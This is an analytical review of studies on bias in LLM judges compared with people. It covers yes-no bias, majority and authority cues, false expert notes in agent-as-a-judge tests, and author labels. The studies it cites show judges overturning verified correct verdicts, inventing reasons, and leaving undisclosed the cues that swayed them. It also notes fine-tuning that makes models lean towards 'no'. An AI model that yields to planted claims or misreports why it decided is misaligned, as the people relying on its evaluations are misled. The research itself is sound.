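Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them in ten recent models, using 20 moral dilemmas instead of texts to grade. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses an action when endorsing it requires a yes ("do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability when endorsing it requires a no ("do you oppose?"). The bias is

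d = p₊ − p₋,

which is 0 for a coherent model, +1 for one that always says yes and −1 for one that always says no. Huang measured d with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. Half the sum of the two values is the pull of the word, and half the difference is the pull of the position.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off, d was −0.91 with "yes" first. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, which implies that d was still −0.49 with "no" first. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter stood for which answer. This left almost no preference for either verdict (+0.04), so the earlier preference came from the word and its position rather than from a tendency to reject the action.

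By contrast, GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning effort set to none had a d of only −0.08, so it would have passed a test that only reversed the question. But when letters replaced the words, it leaned towards the affirmative answer by 0.42. Asking a question both ways is therefore a useful check on a judge, but passing it doesn't guarantee neutrality.

Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text, which a second model then classified. Two classifiers from different families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored. The results correlated at 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings of the same actions, so free-text answers may be a practical way to avoid the yes-or-no problem.

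### People who answered the same questions

The best-matched comparison with people also tests models as decision-makers and advisers, not as judges of text. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then varied the wording of the questions in further studies of both. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an everyday example. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? A model that says no to both questions has given incompatible advice.

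Most of the models leaned towards no in this way, and people did not. The same experiments also found omission bias, a preference for inaction over action, in both people and models, but it was stronger in the models.

In surveys, by contrast, people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect is about 10%. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3, as survey respondents for this and four other biases, and found no consistent pattern. Their acquiescence test had only 176 questions, and Braun criticises its use of phrasings such as "wouldn't you say" because a yes to them can be ambiguous.

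Braun tested five models on a much larger set of questions, mostly about legal texts. One question, for instance, was whether a contract clause was valid. A neutral version offered two options, and other versions asked "Do you agree…?" or "Do you disagree…?" Braun concludes that in English, models are biased towards the word "no" whether they are asked if they agree or if they disagree. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

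The published counts for English don't support that conclusion. A model with no bias toward either word would answer yes to one version and no to the other, so its rates of yes answers for the two versions would average 50%.

| Model | Yes to "Do you agree…?" | Yes to "Do you disagree…?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
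| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the five models leaned towards "yes", as people do, and GPT-4o hardly leaned either way. Braun reached the opposite result by comparing how often each model answered "no" to "Do you disagree…?" with how often it had rejected the proposition in the neutral version. But answering "no" to that question means accepting the proposition, so the right comparison is with how often the model had accepted it in the neutral version. All five models answered "no" less often than they had accepted the proposition.

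This reading also fits the results of Hwang and colleagues, in which the larger Llama models leaned towards yes while GPT-4o leaned very slightly towards no. The direction depends on the model and the task, so we can't generalize that people say yes and models say no. People, too, tend to agree in surveys but showed no such lean in the moral dilemmas. Nobody put Braun's questions to people, so we don't know whether they would show the same bias as the models.

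### Framing scores from outside grading

General suites of bias tests measure framing in other kinds of decision. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 30,000 tests set in management. Each test presents a decision twice, with a difference designed to trigger the bias. If a₁ and a₂ are the model's two answers and y₁ and y₂ are reference values, the score is

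m = k(|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|),

where k is a constant that sets the direction. With k = 1 and both reference values at zero, moving a budget share from 70% to 50% scores 0.29, while moving it from 10% to 0% scores 1. The score therefore measures relative change, and doesn't translate into the share of verdicts that a judge would change.

A model's score in one setting may also be a poor predictor of its score in another. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on some of Malberg's management tests and on CoBBLEr's comparisons of answers. Qwen 2.5 72B shifted least in the management tests, by 2.7 percentage points, but order affected its choices between answers most often, in 66% of cases. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 4.3 points, and order affected its choices in 30% of cases. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, and the management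 tests covered anchoring and other biases rather than framing. Still, anyone choosing a judge by its score on the management tests would have picked the model whose comparisons were most often affected by order.

The format of the conversation can also change the measured bias. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested nine of Malberg's biases, including framing, and added a neutral user message before the decision. This raised the average size of the bias score from 0.350 to 0.436 for Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it from 0.393 to 0.293 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A grading prompt differs from a management scenario by much more than one neutral message, so bias scores from these scenarios may not carry over to grading.

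### Pretraining or fine-tuning

A chatbot's training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions and to give replies that raters prefer. A bias that came from human text should already be present after pretraining.

Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases in moral dilemmas came from. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both the yes–no bias and the omission bias. The pretrained version showed neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. The biases therefore probably come from something about training a chatbot, since fine-tuning alone did not produce them in Centaur.

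The pretrained model's results are weak evidence by themselves, because such models often continue a text instead of answering the question, and erratic answers can hide a bias, as in the earlier example of the noisy rater. Centaur is a better control because it was trained to answer questions of this kind. But it learned from human choices, and that training could have removed an earlier bias. All three models also belong to one family.

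Other research gives pretraining a larger role. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues as showing that instruction tuning amplifies certain biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky swapped the fine-tuning data between two pretrained models and measured more than 30 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds changed the biases somewhat, but less than changing the pretrained model did.

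The two sets of results are compatible. Pretraining may determine most of a model's overall pattern of biases, while chatbot training adds or strengthens particular ones, such as the tendency to answer "no".

The yes–no bias probably didn't come from human text, because neither the people nor the pretrained model in Cheung's experiments showed it. Human ratings could still have caused it. If raters reward cautious replies, a model may learn that "no" is usually the safe answer, even though the raters themselves would answer both versions of a question consistently. A model could inherit a preference for long answers more directly, since raters may have that preference themselves.

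People and chatbots both show omission bias, but the pretrained Llama did not. If that result holds for other model families, a model can develop a human bias without copying it from human writing. Giving the paired questions of Hwang and colleagues, with a grading prompt, to pretrained and fine-tuned versions of one model would show whether judges' contradictions arise in the same way.

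## Majority opinion and claims of authority

A judge may be told that most reviewers disliked an answer or that an expert found it wrong. Such a note looks like evidence, which a reworded question does not, so a judge that gives it some weight is not necessarily making a mistake. The more important questions are how much weight the judge gives it, whether people would give it as much, and whether the judge still follows it after checking the facts.

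### How other people's opinions sway human raters

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others had the same length. People working alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. In the experiment, each participant sat in a group whose other members were secretly following Asch's instructions. On most rounds, the other members all called out the same wrong answer. Participants gave that answer on about 37% of those rounds, though about a quarter of participants never did.

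How often participants conformed depended heavily on the group's size and unanimity. A single opponent hardly swayed anyone, two produced errors on 14% of rounds, and three on 32%. Larger groups added little. One ally who gave the right answer cut errors by about three quarters, and participants also conformed less when they could write their answers privately. Psychologists usually distinguish two causes: people may believe the others know better, and they may not want to stand out. A language model reading about a majority in its prompt has no group to stand out from, so only the first cause seems to apply, unless training on human approval has taught it to agree for the sake of agreeing.

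Voting on a website is closer to grading. In an experiment reported in 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor added a fake vote to randomly chosen comments on a social news site. A fake up-vote made further up-votes 32% more likely and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. Fake down-votes had a less lasting effect because other users tended to correct the rating.

CoBBLEr is still the closest matched comparison between humans and models for majorities. Its crowd workers followed a fake majority both times in 47% of pairs, against 25% by chance. For experts, the closest comparison is probably with the examiners who could see a colleague's mark and moved their own about two thirds of the way towards it.

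### Favourable and unfavourable notes

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven cues, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. They took 500 questions from each of nine sets, on subjects from school mathematics to medicine, and had six models write the answers. Applying both versions of every cue to the 4,500 answers produced 63,000 altered ones, which seven judges scored from 1 to 10. The researchers prompted the judges to be strict and to give a 7 or more only to exceptional answers, which left room for scores to rise.

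The bandwagon cue was a note at the end of the answer with the percentage of earlier reviewers who had liked it. The authority cue concerned sources rather than an expert's opinion. Its favourable version added an invented academic reference, and its unfavourable version added "citation needed" marks and a note that no source supported the claims. Llama-3.1-8B gave an average score of 5.84 without a cue, and the table shows how each cue changed that average.

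| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | Most reviewers approved | −0.46 | Most reviewers disapproved | −1.56 |
| Authority | Invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 |
| Diversity | Author from a well-regarded group | −0.19 | Author is an extremist | −0.94 |
| Verbosity | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Terser wording | −0.60 |
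| Refinement | Carefully revised | +0.77 | Unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
| Prestige | Labelled as GPT-4's | +0.01 | Labelled as GPT-2's | −0.38 |
| Sentiment | Scholarly wording | +0.17 | Emotional wording | −0.07 |

A hostile majority lowered the score more than any other cue, but an approving majority also lowered it. Xu and colleagues compare the overall pattern to negativity bias, people's tendency to give bad information more weight than good. In their view, judges start from a default score and penalise unfavourable cues more readily than they reward favourable ones.

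That doesn't explain why approval should lower a score. Perhaps the judge dislikes finding review statistics inside an answer, whatever they are. Suppose that the note's presence changes the score by n, and that approval and disapproval change it by equal amounts c in opposite directions. Then

n + c = −0.46 and n − c = −1.56,

which gives n = −1.01 and c = 0.55. On this account, the judge reacts equally strongly to approval and disapproval, and the asymmetry comes from a penalty of about one point for the odd note. The same calculation for authority gives a penalty of about 0.4 and a reaction of about 0.4 in each direction. The judge can't be penalising every added note, since the one about careful revision raised scores by 0.77. A note that mentioned reviewers without giving their verdict would help to test this explanation, but the experiment did not include one.

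The effect of a hostile majority also varied with the subject. It was largest on commonsense questions (−2.46) and smallest on medical ones (−1.03). The drop on school mathematics was only 1.21 points, which does not fit well with Xu and colleagues' suggestion that a claimed consensus interferes more with a judge's reasoning than with its recall of facts. "Citation needed" marks led to a drop of 1.25 points on medical questions and 0.41 on mathematics. These results for authority make more sense, because a medical claim needs a source more than a sum does.

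The other judges showed the same general asymmetry. Averaged over all seven unfavourable cues, the drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. These averages don't isolate each judge's reaction to a hostile majority. GPT-4.1's drop was about twice as large (0.75) when the prompt asked the judge to be fair rather than strict.

The judges may not have seen the questions, which could have made the notes more influential. The paper describes a prompt containing both the question and the answer, but its printed templates have a slot only for the answer. Without the questions, the judges could hardly tell whether "the answer is (B)" was correct, and the reviewers' opinion would have been some of the best evidence they had.

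### Whether people ignored the same notes

A drop in score might be reasonable if careful people also thought less of an answer after reading the note. To check this, Xu and colleagues asked graduate students in computer science to compare answers with and without the added material. Three students rated 250 pairs for each of four cues, including bandwagon and authority. They rated facts, logic, completeness and overall quality separately, on a scale from 1 (the altered answer is much worse) through 3 (equal) to 5 (much better).

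The average rating for overall quality was 2.97 for bandwagon notes and 2.96 for authority notes. The researchers used an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30, because an ordinary significance test cannot show that there is no meaningful difference. For all 16 averages, the test ruled out a true average below 2.70 or above 3.30. Xu and colleagues conclude that such notes do not change people's view of an answer's quality, and that the language-model judges overreact to them.

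The students had a much easier task than the judges, however. They saw both versions together and could tell that the text was the same, so "equal" was the obvious reply. Each judge had to score a single version and could use the note as a clue. A judge shown both versions might also call them equal, and a student grading one answer at a time might well mark down an answer that 87% of reviewers had found unhelpful. CoBBLEr's crowd workers, who had to choose between two different answers, didn't ignore the majority.

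Three of the four ratings were also about things that a note at the end can hardly affect, such as whether the altered answer kept all the original facts. The paper doesn't specify whether the students' pairs contained favourable notes, unfavourable ones or both. If they contained both, opposite reactions could have cancelled out in the average. There is therefore still no good human benchmark for the size of the judges' reaction. A fair test would show single answers to two groups of people, one with the notes and one without, and ask both groups to score them on the same scale from 1 to 10.

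### Changing the score from inside the model

Xu and colleagues also looked for the bias in the judge's activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer produces 4,096 activations for each piece of text. The experiment had four steps.

1. The researchers ran the judge on each answer with and without an unfavourable note, and recorded the activations just before it gave its score.
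2. They took the pairs in which the note had lowered the score by at least 2 points, and estimated the direction in which it had moved the activations.
3. They ran the judge on an answer without a note, and pushed the activations at one layer in that direction. The later layers then worked as usual.
4. They ran the judge on an answer with the note, and pushed the activations the opposite way.

The push is an addition, h′ = h + αv, where h is the activations at the chosen layer, v is the learned direction (scaled to length 1), and α is the strength of the push. A negative α reverses the push.

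For the bandwagon note, the push in the third step moved the distribution of scores by 3.43 points, compared with 1.66 for the note itself. The push had a larger effect because the researchers had searched for the strongest one that kept nearly all replies usable and didn't change the ranking of the answers too much. An equally strong push in a random direction moved the scores by only 0.31 points, so the effect didn't come from disturbing the model in general. Pushes in directions learned from other biases moved the scores by 1.38 points on average, which suggests that the biases' directions partly overlap.

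The fourth step was less complete, removing 51% of the bandwagon note's effect and 54% of the effect of the "citation needed" marks on pairs that the researchers had not used to find the direction. Xu and colleagues present the method as a way to study the bias rather than as a cure. It isn't a very impressive cure, since deleting the added text would remove the whole effect.

Pushing a model's activations along this direction is enough to change the score, but the researchers do not claim that a note normally changes the score this way. The directions also come from cases where the note had a strong effect, so they may not describe what happens when a judge reads a note and ignores it. The method requires access to a model's internals, and the researchers studied the activations of only three open models.

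### Ratings after a group discussion

In some AI systems, several models discuss a question before one of them gives the final answer. A judge may then see the discussion along with the answer. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separated the discussion's effect on the answer from its effect on the judge.

The first half of their experiment resembles Asch's. A model answered a question, received the supposed opinions of six named people, and answered again. On questions that invite common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly each new answer supported a particular wrong claim. The average was 14.2% when the model simply answered twice, 32.6% when all six people had made the wrong claim, and 9.0% when all six had been right. The rise of 18 percentage points is smaller than the one in Asch's experiment, but the two are hard to compare because the model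 may not have learned the relevant facts, whereas Asch's participants could see the correct answer.

In the second half, six judges rated the same final answers from 1 to 5, once without the six opinions and once with them. Guerra and colleagues summarise each judge's reaction as a number γ. Six correct opinions multiply the odds of a higher rating by e^γ, and six wrong ones divide the odds by e^γ. Mistral-7B had a γ of +0.637, so correct opinions multiplied its odds of a higher rating by 1.9. Qwen2.5-7B hardly reacted. The other four, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, had negative values down to −0.327, so they gave somewhat lower ratings when the six people were right and somewhat higher ratings when those people were wrong.

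γ doesn't take account of whether the answer being rated agreed with the six people, so it doesn't establish that Mistral conforms to the majority or that the other judges oppose it. The negative values may come from contrast, since an average answer looks better beside six wrong answers than beside six correct ones. A positive value need not be a bias either, because correct opinions contain useful information. When the researchers gave the open-weight judges an answer key, the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points.

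Their statistical model also assumes that seeing a discussion has no general effect on ratings. If judges rated an answer lower whenever it came with opinions, whatever they said, as Llama-3.1-8B seems to have done with review statistics, γ would not measure this effect.

### Whether reasoning protects a judge

Asking a judge to reason before scoring does not seem to help much. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the unfavourable cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.35 points with step-by-step reasoning and by 0.36 without it. Under the more lenient prompt, the drop was slightly larger with reasoning (0.86 points) than without it (0.75).

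Models trained to reason at length are also susceptible to majority and authority cues, according to Guerra and colleagues, who cite the study by Wang, Lou and others. The models in that study are from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, mostly resisted a majority cue in the test by Yin and colleagues.

These judges could only read and reason about text. In a newer arrangement called "agent-as-a-judge", the judge can also run code, query databases and open files to check whether another AI system has done its task. One would expect such a judge to give more weight to what it finds than to what someone claims.

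### A false expert report against the judge's own checks

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with about 980 tasks that AI systems had attempted, such as reorganising files, fixing software and researching questions on the web. The researchers knew which attempts had succeeded. Four judges investigated each attempt three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then added a note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict, and had the judges investigate three more times.

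In one example, the task was to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the database and passed the work with a stated confidence of 0.99. With the note, it again found all 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. But it failed the work with a confidence of 0.70, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Because the verdicts were opposite, the change was much larger than the difference between 0.99 and 0.70.

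The table pools the five collections of tasks.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% (287 of 747) | 65% (150 of 232) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% (196 of 691) | 42% (120 of 289) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% (169 of 707) | 46% (126 of 273) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% (78 of 731) | 33% (81 of 247) |

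In every collection, false notes led every judge to reverse some correct verdicts, at rates from 3% to 77%. The 77% rate comes from only 47 tasks, and the 3% rate may be mostly noise, which the measure doesn't subtract. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the notes but the most easily swayed by them, so a more accurate judge isn't necessarily harder to sway.

Even so, deferring to a real expert could be a sensible policy. All four judges followed the note more often when it was true than when it was false, so their own checks had some influence. If an expert is right on two thirds of the tasks and makes mistakes unrelated to the judge's, and if notes that agree with the judge change nothing, Opus 4.7 would gain about 100 correct verdicts (two thirds of 150) and lose about 96 (a third of 287). The other three judges would also gain more than they lost. Most domain experts should be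 right more than two thirds of the time. The harmful cases still look like errors, because the judge could check the note and had often already found the right answer.

Brown and colleagues used a panel of three language models to classify the harmful changes by comparing the judge's investigations with and without the note. In about 67% of Sonnet 4.6's cases and 75% of Opus's, the judge had reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. The two open-weight judges more often invented a reason or stopped looking too soon. In one case, a judge confirmed that all nine files were in the right folders, then failed the work by inventing the reason that they were in a backup copy. In another, a judge read that the work was complete, stopped looking too soon and accepted an analysis of 12 made-up employees. Without the note, it had checked the real database and found more than 300,000.

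The two Claude models made harmful changes somewhat more often when they took more steps to investigate, while the open-weight models made them less often. Harder tasks may both take longer and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't show that checking makes Claude more deferential.

### What makes a claim persuasive

The wording of the note matters at least as much as its source. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed attempts with a fixed list of possible errors and asked which errors each attempt contained. They then added a note that attributed every listed error to the attempt. The table shows how many previously unmarked errors the judge marked after the note was added.

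| Source named in the note | Additional errors marked |
|---|---|
| Domain expert | 80% |
| Reviewer | 69% |
| No source | 62% |
| Automated checker | 54% |
| Earlier LLM judge | 38% |

Citing an expert therefore added 18 percentage points to the effect of a plain assertion with no source. Confidence mattered more. A note from an automated checker that the attempt "definitely" contained the errors had an effect of 62%, against 22% for a note that it "possibly" did. Giving more weight to experts and confident claims is reasonable, and a careful person might do the same. But the judge accepted most of the claims even without a source, which is harder to defend when it could have checked them.

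False reports of failure were again more persuasive than false reports of success, overturning more correct verdicts in four of the five collections. For web research, the rates were 53% and 14%. False reports of success did more damage only in the collection of software repairs, where many attempts came with passing tests. Together with the results of Xu and colleagues, this suggests that LLM judges tend to give criticism more weight than praise. The users of the news site showed the opposite tendency, though voting is a very different task from inspecting someone's work.

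In a separate test on Sonnet 4.6, a single line warning the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut the rate of harmful changes from 18% to 5%. But it also cut the rate at which true notes corrected wrong verdicts from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning with this cue in mind, so it might work less well against an unexpected one.

### Whether judges mention the cue

In the database example, the judge openly gave the expert's opinion as its reason, so anyone reading the explanation could discount the verdict. Other explanations left out the expert's influence. In one web research task, a judge noticed that an answer about films named a source in a footnote but didn't link to it. The judge accepted the footnote when it hadn't been shown the note, but failed the answer when it had. The reasons that Brown and colleagues quote for the failure concern the missing link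 and a questionable choice of source, not the expert. The researchers classify both cases as over-trust, so their figures don't show how often judges acknowledged deferring.

Other research suggests that models often don't acknowledge what influenced their answers. Brown and colleagues cite *The Silent Judge*, a 2025 paper by Marioriyad, Rohban and Baghshah, in which judges gave most credit to answers labelled as an expert's, less to those labelled as an ordinary person's, and least to those labelled as a language model's. The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the labels, which is why the paper's subtitle describes the bias as "unacknowledged". Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, cite earlier work on the same problem outside grading, in which reasoning models seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

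An explanation can also change when the verdict doesn't. Tapwal and colleagues had judges compare pairs of summaries without labels, with true labels, with swapped labels, and with an official-looking badge that contained no information. They then took the pairs where the verdict stayed the same under swapped labels and measured how far the explanation had moved. For two explanations x and y, converted into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, the distance is

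δ(x, y) = (1 − cos(x, y)) / 2,

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. A second measure recorded whether the explanation's language suited the summary that the label favoured.

Tapwal and colleagues found that labels and badges substantially shifted the judges' verdicts and explanations. Some of the measured distance between explanations could be ordinary variation, because a judge may word its reasons differently each time and the formula doesn't subtract this. This is less of a problem for the second measure, since random rewording shouldn't consistently suit the label. To reduce the bias, they had the judges write notes with quotations from the source before stating any preference, then score the summaries from those notes alone. This made the judges considerably less sensitive to the cues.

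People do not reliably report this kind of influence either. When Asch interviewed his participants afterwards, all those who had gone along with the group underestimated how often they had done so.

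## Labels saying that a person or an AI wrote the text

A label can also identify a text's author to a rater. Attribution bias occurs when a claim about the author changes a rater's verdict on the same text. Such claims are becoming common because many journals and conferences now require authors to disclose how they used AI.

The best-matched comparisons between people and models are for this bias. In three recent experiments, people and models judged the same texts under the same labels and answered in the same format, but the results differed. Labels changed models' judgments much more than people's in one experiment, shifted both in the same direction in another, and changed only people's judgments in the third.

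### How much people mark down AI writing

People often think less of a text when they believe an AI wrote it. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes a series of experiments in which this belief lowered ratings of creative writing. In two of them, with 423 and 1,280 participants, the researchers tested whether the belief produced mixed feelings and found that it only made judgments more negative.

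The penalty for an AI label is usually small, and a study can easily miss it. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, analysed 641 people's ratings of relationship advice, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Each participant saw either the same label on all the advice or no label.

| Actual author | Quality under "human" label | No label | Quality under "AI" label |
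|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Festor and colleagues found little evidence of a penalty, because the effect of the label (p = 0.038) missed their threshold of 0.01. But averaged over both kinds of advice, quality scores were 0.17 points higher under the human label than under the AI label. This gap is slightly larger than the statistically significant one in the health experiment described below, so the studies' different conclusions come more from their statistics than from their results. The actual author had a larger effect than the label, with GPT-4's advice scoring 0.44 points higher than human advice.

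### Choosing between Queneau and GPT-4

In 1947 the French writer Raymond Queneau published *Exercises in Style*, which retells a dull incident on a bus in 99 ways. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation. They had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in the same styles, such as a sonnet, a dream or Cockney dialect. Raters saw both versions and picked the one that better captured the style.

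The raters were 556 people and 13 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4 but not GPT-4. Each person judged five styles, and each model judged all 30 styles three times. One group of people saw no labels. A second group saw the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", and a third saw the same labels swapped. The table shows how often raters chose GPT-4's version.

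| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the true labels raised GPT-4's share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among models. All 13 models shifted more than people did. Llama 4 Maverick shifted the least and GPT-3.5 Turbo the most.

One of these labels named a famous author, so they differed in more than whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". The bias was about as large as before in both tests. It was also similar when they set the models' temperature to zero to reduce noise.

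They didn't repeat the test on people, so some of the 13.7 points may come from Queneau's name rather than from his being human. In that case, the real gap between people and models is wider. His reputation probably didn't matter much, because 69% of the participants had never heard of the book, and excluding the others didn't change the conclusion.

A second study tested whether the models' bias depended on GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models each wrote all 30 exercises, and each model then judged every version against Queneau's. Swapping the labels raised the rate at which the models chose the AI version from 39.9% to 65.7%.

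The judges changed their choice in 32.5% of these pairs. Together, the two figures imply that a judge picked the human-labeled text both times in about 29% of pairs and the AI-labeled text both times in about 3%. Most of the changes were therefore due to the label rather than noise.

### Reasons that changed sides with the label

The models also explained their choices, and the explanations often reversed when the labels were swapped. For example, Queneau's science-fiction exercise contains invented words such as "astrohelicoptering". Claude Sonnet 4 cited this word as a sign of real imagination when the exercise had its true label, but as a distraction from the story when it had the AI label.

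Some of the reasons were false. When the labels were correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Queneau's haiku and praised its imagery. When the labels were swapped, it chose a haiku by Mistral Nemo on the grounds that it followed the 5-7-5 syllable pattern more closely. Mistral Nemo's poem has four lines and doesn't follow that pattern, while Wright's translation of Queneau's haiku follows it exactly.

Two researchers tested categories of argument on a sample, and Haverals and Martin then had three language models use them to classify the arguments in 5,846 pairs of explanations. When a judge discussed formal rules in both explanations, the argument switched from one text to the other in 30% of cases. Arguments about clarity switched in 9%. For every type of argument, at least 85% of the switches favoured whichever text had the human label.

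The judges wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations don't show how the label influenced the choice. Reading a judge's reasons is also a poor way to detect the bias, because each explanation sounds sensible on its own. The human raters gave no reasons in this experiment, so nobody knows whether theirs would have reversed in the same way.

### Trust in health answers

*Label Effects* (2026) asked for ratings instead of choices. Sun, Wu and colleagues took 150 health questions with answers by professionals and had GPT-4o write a second answer to each. Forty people read 12 answers each, and every answer had a label crediting it to a human or an AI, regardless of who had written it. These participants rated statements such as "I trust this information" from 1 to 5, and the average was the trust score. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated the answers by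 the same method.

People's trust averaged 3.80 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. All eight models also gave higher scores under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. As with the relationship advice, people preferred the answers GPT-4o actually wrote, scoring them 3.85 and the professionals' answers 3.62.

The paper gives two different sets of statistics for the human results. The effect of the label has p < 0.001 and an effect size of 0.39 in the text, but p = 0.01 and an effect size of 0.23 in the table. The effect of the true author has p = 0.024 in the text and p < 0.001 in the table. The two sets may come from different tests, since the text names an analysis of variance and the appendix names another method for repeated ratings. The label effect is significant either way, but its size is uncertain.

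According to the appendix, the human label on the participants' screens read "Human Professionals", so the effect may come partly from trust in expertise and not only from human authorship.

Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the label more often when it named a human, and at the answer more often when the label named an AI. This fits the idea that a human label reassures readers, while an AI label makes them check the text.

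Sun and colleagues looked for something similar in six open-weight models. Attention weights are numbers that set how much each part of a text contributes to the model's next step. For the label and for the answer, the researchers added up the weights at the moment of rating and divided by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). They then compared the two densities:

log(attention per token of the label / attention per token of the answer).

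The result was above zero for every model, and higher for human labels than for AI labels. But when the researchers replaced the label with the meaningless text "[TAG]" as a control, that text often drew more attention than the human label, which suggests that the models' attention is not equivalent to the human gaze. Despite this attention, the models' trust scores hardly changed, staying closer to those for human-labelled answers than to those for AI-labelled ones.

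The scores with "[TAG]" also suggest that the models were penalising the AI label rather than rewarding the human one.

The researchers also measured how uncertain each model was, using the entropy of the probabilities p(y) that it gave to the five possible scores:

E = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

Entropy was higher under AI labels. This might be a side effect of the lower scores, because a model that splits its probability between 3 and 4 has higher entropy than one that puts nearly all of it on 4. Sun and colleagues describe the gaze and attention results as correlates and don't claim that they explain the ratings.

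### Comments with flawed arguments

The third experiment produced almost the opposite result. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) used readers' comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One, for example, argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should keep to the tradition. After a short introduction to fallacies, 505 people each rated the logic of 32 comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. In reality, people had written all the comments with help from AI.

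| Label | Logic of flawed comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |

Labelling flawed comments as human-written raised their ratings by almost one point compared with no label. The human label made no clear difference to sound comments, which averaged 3.84. The AI label barely changed the ratings of either kind, so people were favouring comments labelled as human rather than penalising those labelled as AI.

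GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments three times each, with the same instructions about the labels. Overall, their ratings varied a little with the label, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The result held when the models reasoned step by step and when they were prompted to act as experts.

These models weren't especially good at spotting fallacies, though. Gemini rated sound comments 1.2 points higher than flawed ones, and the other two models rated them about 0.7 points higher. People rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher when they saw no label, but only about 0.5 points higher under the human label.

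Nahar and colleagues suggest that a human label makes people less careful. That would explain why only the flawed comments benefited from the label, since careless readers miss flaws. People also finished the task faster when the label was "human" or "human with AI assistance" (about 25 minutes, compared with 28). The gaze results from the health experiment also fit this explanation, because people looked at the answer less when the label credited a human.

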